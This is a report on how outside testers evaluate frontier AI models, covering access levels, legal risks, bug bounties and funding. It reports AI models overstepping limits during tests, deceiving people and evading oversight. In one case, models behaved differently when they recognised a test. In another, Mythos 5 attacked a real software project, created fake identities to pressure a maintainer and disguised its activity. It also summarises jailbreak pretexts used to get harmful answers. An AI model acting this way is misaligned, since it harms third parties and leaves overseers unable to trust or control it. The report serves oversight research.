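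More access in one area can partly make up for restrictions in another. For example, a tester who has only a few days can use token probabilities to get a precise estimate from fewer samples. But even complete knowledge of the training data won't make a backdoor easy to find by prompting, and a tester with one week may not have time to study the data.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It doesn't explain what this means in practice, but it describes three standards that could qualify. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

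| Level and wording in the Code | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters off | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
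| AL2, "the state of the art" | AL1 plus token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, and filter responses | AL1 plus private tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Models with much greater capabilities than earlier ones |
| AL3, "more innovative" | AL2 plus activations, gradients, training towards goals the tester defines, and full access to filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | Large jumps in capability where the release decision depends on the results |

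This mapping is the researchers' own interpretation. They warn that a company could follow best practice, or even the state of the art, and still fall short of the Code. They base their case for AL1 partly on the Code's rules for monitoring after release, which require companies to give outsiders the versions with the fewest safeguards. They argue that a full risk assessment should require at least the same access.

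They consider AL2 clearly within reach because companies have already provided several of its elements on different occasions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, filter scores and lists of known weaknesses. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

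The labels don't yet have a fixed meaning. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but places the raw chain of thought in AL2. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the chain of thought under RUSI's definition but not under the original one.

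### Evidence that deeper access changes results

Stephen Casper and others made the first full argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, black-box results depend on which inputs testers choose, and testers who don't know how a model was built may misread what caused its answers. Casper's group concluded that rigorous audits may require access to the model's internals and to information about its design, training and filters. Casper also helped develop the three access levels, in a paper that relies heavily on this earlier one, so the two papers don't independently support the same conclusion.

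Charnock and colleagues cite experiments by Che and colleagues (2025) to show that attacks on a model's internal states or parameters can uncover dangerous capabilities that testers miss entirely when they only send prompts. The evidence comes from open-weight models and applies less directly to closed products, because ordinary customers can't edit a model's activations. A failure that appears only after such an edit shows that the model has the ability, but not whether a customer could reach it. The company would still want to know, since a future jailbreak might release the same ability.

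A newer argument for looking inside models is that they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and tracked how often it took covert actions, the project's measure of deceptive behaviour. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

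A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research wants companies to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as internal testers unless the companies can show that it is unnecessary. At a minimum, it wants outsiders to get the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune. If a company's own staff suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do so too.

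Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this policy. It also advises evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, which is a much stronger assumption than the rates it cites support. The o3 experiment is better evidence, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed its reasoning. However, the experiment required permission to edit a chain of thought, and it doesn't establish that outsiders need access to activations. The evidence on activations comes from Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic needed to examine Mythos Preview's activations to interpret its test results, outsiders who can't do the same have good reason to be less confident in theirs.

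### One biology question, three versions of a model

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a model could help someone fix a failed step in growing a dangerous virus. She puts the same question to the public product, to the model with its input and output filters switched off, and to a helpful-only version. What she can conclude depends on both the answer and the version that gave it:

| Version | It refuses | An expert judges its advice correct | An expert judges its advice wrong |
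|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The safeguards stopped this wording from this account. The model may still know the answer. | The model knows the answer, and a customer can get it. | The model may not know, or the product may have sent the question to a weaker model. |
| Filters off | The model's refusal training stopped this wording. It may still know the answer. | The model knows the answer and its refusal training failed. The filters may still protect the public. | The model may not know, or its training may have made it evasive. |
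| Helpful-only | Some refusal training remains, so the biologist learns little about its ability. | The model knows the answer. The biologist learns nothing about the safeguards. | The model probably doesn't know, provided she gave it several attempts and suitable tools. |

She learns most by comparing the results from all three versions. If the first two refuse and the helpful-only model answers correctly, the model has dangerous knowledge and the company is relying on its safeguards to keep users from getting it. She should attack those safeguards next. If the model also answers correctly with only its filters off, then only the filters blocked this question in the public product. If even the helpful-only model fails after a serious effort, a jailbreak probably wouldn't help an attacker much with this question.

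If she saw only the public product's refusal, she couldn't tell these situations apart and might report a dangerous model as harmless. She could also raise a false alarm if she lacked the right expertise, because a helpful-only model may give a fluent answer that would fail in the laboratory. Even a correct answer to one question doesn't prove that a novice could complete the whole process. To check a negative result, she would want grey-box access so that she could train the model on laboratory procedures, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

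### What could go wrong

Companies have practical reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from token probabilities. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Leaked records of successful attacks on a filter would help criminals, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access, and the few with the right experience may be busy. The researchers think companies can probably manage these problems, mainly because other industries already let auditors and inspectors handle sensitive material.

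Hurel and colleagues describe one well-known leak that began with outside researchers. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had given the researchers the model itself, which is much riskier than letting them study it on the company's servers. Most of RUSI's other examples involve employees, customers or unrelated software. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, so there is little public evidence about the danger from testers.

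To sort these risks, RUSI held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project. The result was the Access–Risk Matrix, a table with a row for each kind of access and a column for each kind of security failure. A rating is high if the access is a main route to the failure, medium if it makes the failure meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Some of the ratings are:

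| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High | Not applicable |
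| Test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High | Not applicable |

A company can use the matrix to tailor its precautions to a request. If testers only want to run probes, the company could let them read activations but not change anything, and stop them from exporting files. That would address theft and accidental exposure, the two risks the matrix rates high for reading internals, and avoid the greater risks of letting outsiders alter the model.

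Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and companies shouldn't read them as probabilities. The ratings also don't account for how much risk a tester adds. Sending prompts is rated high for bypassing safeguards, but any customer of a public product can try that, so a tester with an ordinary account adds almost no risk. The added risk becomes substantial when the company gives the tester something customers don't have.

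### Controlled interfaces, enclaves and contracts

Testers can study a model's internals without having their own copy of it. Through a controlled interface, they can send commands to the company's servers and get back the measurements they need, while the model's parameters stay on those servers. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that processes data without revealing it to the people who use the machine. In principle, an enclave would let a company keep its model private while an evaluator kept the test questions private. Charnock and colleagues report that such privacy tools still need to be more efficient for very large computations, and that secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once.

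Many useful precautions are more ordinary. Companies can log what testers do, give them only the access each test requires, and issue accounts that expire automatically. They can also have testers read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Contracts can cover confidentiality, the deletion of data after the test and how quickly the two sides must report a breach. These measures add to the staff time that companies worry about. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and using standard terms so that lawyers don't have to negotiate every term each time.

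In RUSI's list of remedies, developers are responsible for all the technical controls, and developers and evaluators share responsibility for most of the procedures and contract terms. But evaluators keep passwords and test results on their own computers, which the developer's controls may not cover.

### Two attacks on METR

METR (2026) describes how it protects unreleased models. Staff refer to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. Most systems accept logins only from approved devices, and software monitors the logs for signs of a break-in.

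A month later, an attacker got in through a server outside this system. According to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had relied largely on AI to write the app, which had a flaw that silently disabled the login check. The attacker found the site and asked an agent for the key it used to reach a developer's public models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages during large evaluations. The developer had also provided the credits free and without a spending limit.

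In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for vulnerabilities and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. METR had also introduced a bug in its public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished test data. It had mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models in the database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug.

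METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, begun reviewing researchers' apps before they go online, and added spending alerts to its keys where possible. If companies grant the deeper access that Apollo wants, attackers will have more to gain from breaking into evaluators, so evaluators' security will matter more.

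### When a tested model attacked a real software project

Hurel and colleagues focused on people who abuse access or make mistakes, and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model. In July 2026, two months after they published, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to deal with a model misbehaving.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure their full ability, AISI switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and connected the agents to the internet, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

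In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left instructions and accounts online for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

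AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sealed test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Flawed instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the necessary instructions.

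The behaviour began on July 25, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI noticed on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

UK AISI said in August that it was building tighter network controls and monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test. It also added checks that each task was solvable in the intended way, and decided to require staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that by October internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported extensive work on monitoring and isolating test environments.

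The institute's researchers also recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Testers who can read a model's chain of thought should therefore be wary of treating it as a true account of why the model acted. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

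### Accidental connections and OpenAI's response

Models in other tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, told the models in one exercise that they were offline, but a configuration error had left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed this to a misconfigured third-party test environment. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said all these incidents and the institute's had the same failure: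 nobody was monitoring the agents.

On August 4, OpenAI announced that it would review its approach to outside testing over the following weeks. The review would cover how the company identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI also planned to set expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to create clearer procedures for reporting incidents. It promised to discuss shared practices with government institutes, evaluators and other AI companies. The announcement contained no new rules for testers. Irregular had already paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment, and was preparing a paper on how to run cyber tests safely.

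## How outsiders test released products and the legal risks they run

Independent testers can start with an ordinary account, but to open one they must accept terms of service that often prohibit the tests they plan to run.

### From opening an account to publishing a finding

A researcher who wants to test whether a chatbot gives children dangerous dieting advice must first agree to the terms of service. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred users from reverse-engineering the service, extracting its output automatically or bypassing its safety measures. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a broad reading of such clauses can deter people from looking for flaws. If the researcher registers as a 13-year-old, she may also break a rule against giving false information.

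The tester must then decide whether to use the app or the programming interface. Children would use the app, but she would have to type each question there and would run into message limits. The programming interface would let her repeat a question hundreds of times, but it may lack the app's protections for young users. She would do best to use both and report which results came from each.

An outside tester's prompts may look like those of a malicious user, so the company may suspend her account before she finishes. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Gary Marcus and Southen described the episode in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). A banned tester can try to open another account, but that may break the terms again and weaken any later claim that she acted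 in good faith.

The product may also change during the study. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model too flattering. Anyone who tested ChatGPT that weekend studied a version that was soon withdrawn. Companies don't announce every change to a filter or system prompt, so researchers need to record the date and save the full conversation for each test.

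If she finds a problem, she may struggle to report it. Longpre and Appel note that many companies offer only an email address, which gives a tester no good way to stay anonymous or work with the company on a fix. They add that many researchers never report what they find, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems have the same flaw. She can publish without permission, but she has to weigh the risk that others will copy the attack against the risk to children if she waits.

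### Harms that independent testers have found

Many of the outside organisations that developers name in their system cards specialise in weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their overseers. Companies also test for more everyday harms, but campaign groups and newspapers can investigate these without waiting for a developer to hire them.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025) and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. They then sent 60 prompts through OpenAI's programming interface 20 times each and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. Because the group chose the prompts, that percentage doesn't show how often a child using the app would get such advice. OpenAI told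 the Associated Press that it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. It introduced parental controls that September, but the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had already sued the company, so the change can't be credited to CCDH alone.

In January 2026, after users had flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of real people made by xAI's chatbot Grok, xAI restricted the feature. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how Reuters tested the restrictions. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and told Grok that the person pictured did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts and 29 of 43 later ones. xAI replied with a stock message, "Legacy Media Lies". The reporters needed no special access, and they used their own pictures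 to avoid harming anyone else.

WIRED tested OpenAI's video generator for discrimination in *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025). Its reporters made 250 videos from simple prompts, using each prompt more than once. The pilots, chief executives and professors in the videos were men, while the flight attendants, receptionists and childcare workers were women. OpenAI said that bias was an industry-wide problem and that it was studying changes to its training data and prompt handling. The company gave few details, so outsiders could check for progress only by repeating the test.

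### Contract, computer-misuse law and copyright

A company's most obvious claim against a tester is breach of contract. The company would have to prove that the tester caused a loss, which is hard if she only asked a chatbot some questions, but she would still need a lawyer. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of breaking its terms by collecting posts automatically, and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

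Companies can also cite their terms when someone sues them. The New York Times used ChatGPT's output as evidence in its copyright case against OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products with prompts that violated the company's terms.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could lawfully use. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, despite his improper motive, because the part of the computer he entered was open to him. It did not decide whether a contract alone can close part of a computer to someone.

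A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington had considered the case of researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. The judge concluded that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act.

After these rulings, it is hard to describe an ordinary prompt from a valid account as a break-in. The risk is greater if a tester evades a ban, uses someone else's login or gets an AI agent to hand over another customer's files. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy protects testers only from federal prosecutors, and companies can still bring civil claims under the Act if they meet its conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000. It also covers only work that looks for security flaws, and a prosecutor might not count a test for racial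 bias or bad medical advice.

Copyright law adds a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, with damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. It isn't clear that this covers jailbreaks, because a chatbot's refusal usually limits what the model says to a user who already has access to it. The law is more likely to apply if a tester also bypasses a login or extracts protected software.

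Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In October 2024, the Librarian renewed the exemption for good-faith security research but rejected a new one for research into bias and other trustworthiness problems in generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. This reasoning suggests that Section 1201 is not the main problem for people who only send prompts, but it gives them no immunity. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

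 The uncertainty probably has most effect on people without an employer or a lawyer behind them.

### Safe harbours and a shared way to report flaws

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits, provided that researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue can still stop their testing by banning their accounts.

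The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a good-faith researcher. Someone who wants to build a bomb can claim to be testing a chatbot, and a company that couldn't suspend suspicious accounts would lose one of its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, and offer a fair way to appeal against suspensions. They object to policies that let the company judge good faith at its "sole discretion", as Meta's and Anthropic's did at the time, because a tester can't find out whether the company's promise protects her before it has seen her findings.

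A year later, Longpre and 33 co-authors turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw, in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the paper has four practical parts:

- A standard report would identify the system, the time of the test, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful replies, it would also say how often they occur.
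- Model legal wording would commit companies not to sue unless they had evidence that a tester broke their rules for research.
- Flaw bounties would pay for safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security holes.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and send them to every company affected.

A standard report on the dieting study would include the age the researcher gave, her prompts and the number of harmful replies out of the total, so the company could repeat the test without guessing what she had done. The coordination centre matters because a trick that works on one model often works on others. The researcher might not know which companies have built products on the same model, and telling them one at a time would leave some exposed for longer.

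Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had examined software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. The researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. They said that developers had fixed the five flaws they had made public, but that many of the dozens they had reported privately had not yet been fixed.

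Conventional software security at least has customary deadlines for disclosing flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and it sets no deadline for Anthropic to act when an outsider reports a harmful reply from Claude.

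Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, although the paper still described the scope as ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a more limited promise. They agreed not to take legal action against outside evaluators who are given access for monitoring after release, if the evaluators follow certain rules. A researcher with an ordinary account would not necessarily qualify.

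### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty combines permission with a possible payment. The company publishes the products that people may attack, the methods they may use and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A tester submits a report, the company tries to reproduce the problem, and the reward usually depends on its severity. Four programmes from 2025 give an idea of the sums:

| Programme | What could earn the top reward | Top reward | Who could take part |
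|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 | Anyone who followed the rules |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology | The first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten test questions | $25,000 | Vetted testers under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons filters | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 | Testers whom Anthropic accepted |
| Google, AI products | An attack that makes a major product take harmful actions | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone who followed the rules |

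A bounty's scope determines what people look for. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and harmful text, and asked users to report them through the product instead. It isn't clear that any of the four programmes would have paid for the CCDH or WIRED findings. Longpre and Appel criticise the common practice of limiting bounties to security flaws. A broader bounty would be harder to run, though, because people may disagree about which replies are harmful.

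Secrecy rules also vary. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty covered all prompts, replies and findings. A published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, so there is good reason for this secrecy. But if OpenAI decided that a finding did not qualify, the tester could not publish it for others to judge.

Bounties can buy a lot of effort cheaply. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its new filters. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations, and it paid $55,000 to the four who passed every level. That comes to about $15 an hour across all participants, but most of them earned nothing, so testers who need a reliable income may prefer contract work.

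### Verified access to restricted models

Some tests require more access than an ordinary account provides. Since 2026, companies have increasingly limited their strongest cybersecurity abilities to vetted users. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of important software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the company later expanded a programme in which vetted security professionals can test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and businesses apply on behalf of their teams.

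These programmes mainly serve people who defend computer systems. A security engineer has a fairly clear way to get access, but a psychologist who studies chatbots and teenagers may not. Older researcher-access schemes, such as OpenAI's, accept a wider range of subjects but mostly provide credits for models that the public can already use.

Restricted release shuts out many independent testers, although it also keeps the public away from the flaws they would have found. Releasing a filtered version creates a bigger problem. Fable 5's filters, for instance, keep ordinary testers from learning how well the model could hack if the filters failed. Vetted testers may be able to find out, but the company chooses them and can withdraw their access.

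### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that develops AI cybersecurity tools for military use, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. The Washington Post was first to report the claim, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral said they took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

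Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had earlier tried for several days to breach Anthropic's own software and failed. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

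The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Yildirim reports that the hack took place under Anthropic's bounty programme. But Anthropic said Cathedral had violated the programme's terms by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

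Outsiders can't settle the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic without the programme's rules and a full log of what the agents did. Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells security, and one of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was a few weeks from listing its shares. Both agree that the agents got in through other companies' software.

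The case shows other testers that a bounty gives them only limited permission. That permission usually depends on following the rules, and a company generally can't authorise attacks on its suppliers' systems. AI agents make it harder to stay within these limits, because they can move between connected systems faster than a person can check who owns each one. The intrusion tested Anthropic's corporate security and provides no evidence about whether Claude's safeguards work.

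### Four chatbots and four attack plans

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). GAO chose them because they were the four most used platforms, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans, each in less than 12 hours.

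Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO's investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but was concerned that the chatbots had assembled it into a workable plan within hours, which might otherwise take weeks or months.

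ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO they continually test their systems and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

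GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform, so it can't give a failure rate for any of them. But all four attempts succeeded, which would have happened less than 5% of the time if the average chance of success had been below about 47%. That estimate applies to skilled investigators who kept trying for hours, and a less experienced attacker might have given up or lost the account. To measure how much the chatbots helped, researchers would need a human uplift trial.

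CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a separate test by Tech Against Terrorism, in which three in five models failed. The two results support the same general concern, but they don't rank the products GAO tested. GAO withheld details that might help an attacker and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. It shared its findings with the companies on request so they could look for the weaknesses, but their customers can't tell which chatbot did worst.

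## The people, money and computing power behind outside testing

Investigators would have to repeat hours of skilled work many times to measure how often each chatbot fails a test like GAO's, and most organisations that specialise in such work are small.

### Staff and budgets

| Organisation | Staff | Budget | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | UK government |
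| CAISI | Not stated | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | US government |
| METR | About 35 | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | Donations |

The AI Security Institute also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

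Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in the House would raise this to $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan, which includes writing standards and briefing officials as well as testing. More money might not be enough. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

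METR raised $13.6 million in 2024, almost all of it in donations, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That year it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. METR also lists the UK institute among its funders and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

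Comparable figures are not readily available for Apollo Research, SecureBio or Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI models. Their workload is growing. Anthropic now uses SecureBio as an evaluator, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the organisation's first steps towards working inside AI companies.

Developers disclose little about how many of their own people test models, but they clearly have far more people available than outside testers do. Microsoft's team of more than 70 for GPT-5 was about twice the size of METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) calls METR's 35 or so employees plainly too few to oversee a company that employs thousands. That comparison is a little unfair, since most of Anthropic's employees don't test models. But METR's team inside Anthropic has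 six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and they can't follow everything the company does.

Other firms could add capacity. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, already evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told her that many existing evaluations only measure performance and miss things such as how much a model's replies vary. Anthropic has also taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator.

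### What a serious test uses up

Skilled staff are the first expense. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that most staff at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. METR paid its highest-paid employee about $244,000 in 2024. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR must compete with AI companies for staff because it has to follow the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments. The pool of skilled people is small enough that they move between AI companies and testing organisations in both directions. Curi notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR.

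Testing AI agents also uses a lot of computing power. Developers charge by the token, and an agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or writes. For *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute gave models different token budgets and measured how many tasks they completed. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated length of task that the best models could usually complete from roughly two hours to 14 hours. A tester who can't afford the larger budget may therefore report that a dangerous model is fairly weak.

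A tester who runs 100 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 50 billion tokens. If the developer charges $1 per million tokens, that would cost $50,000. Some tests need fewer tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the models stopped improving within their usual token budgets.

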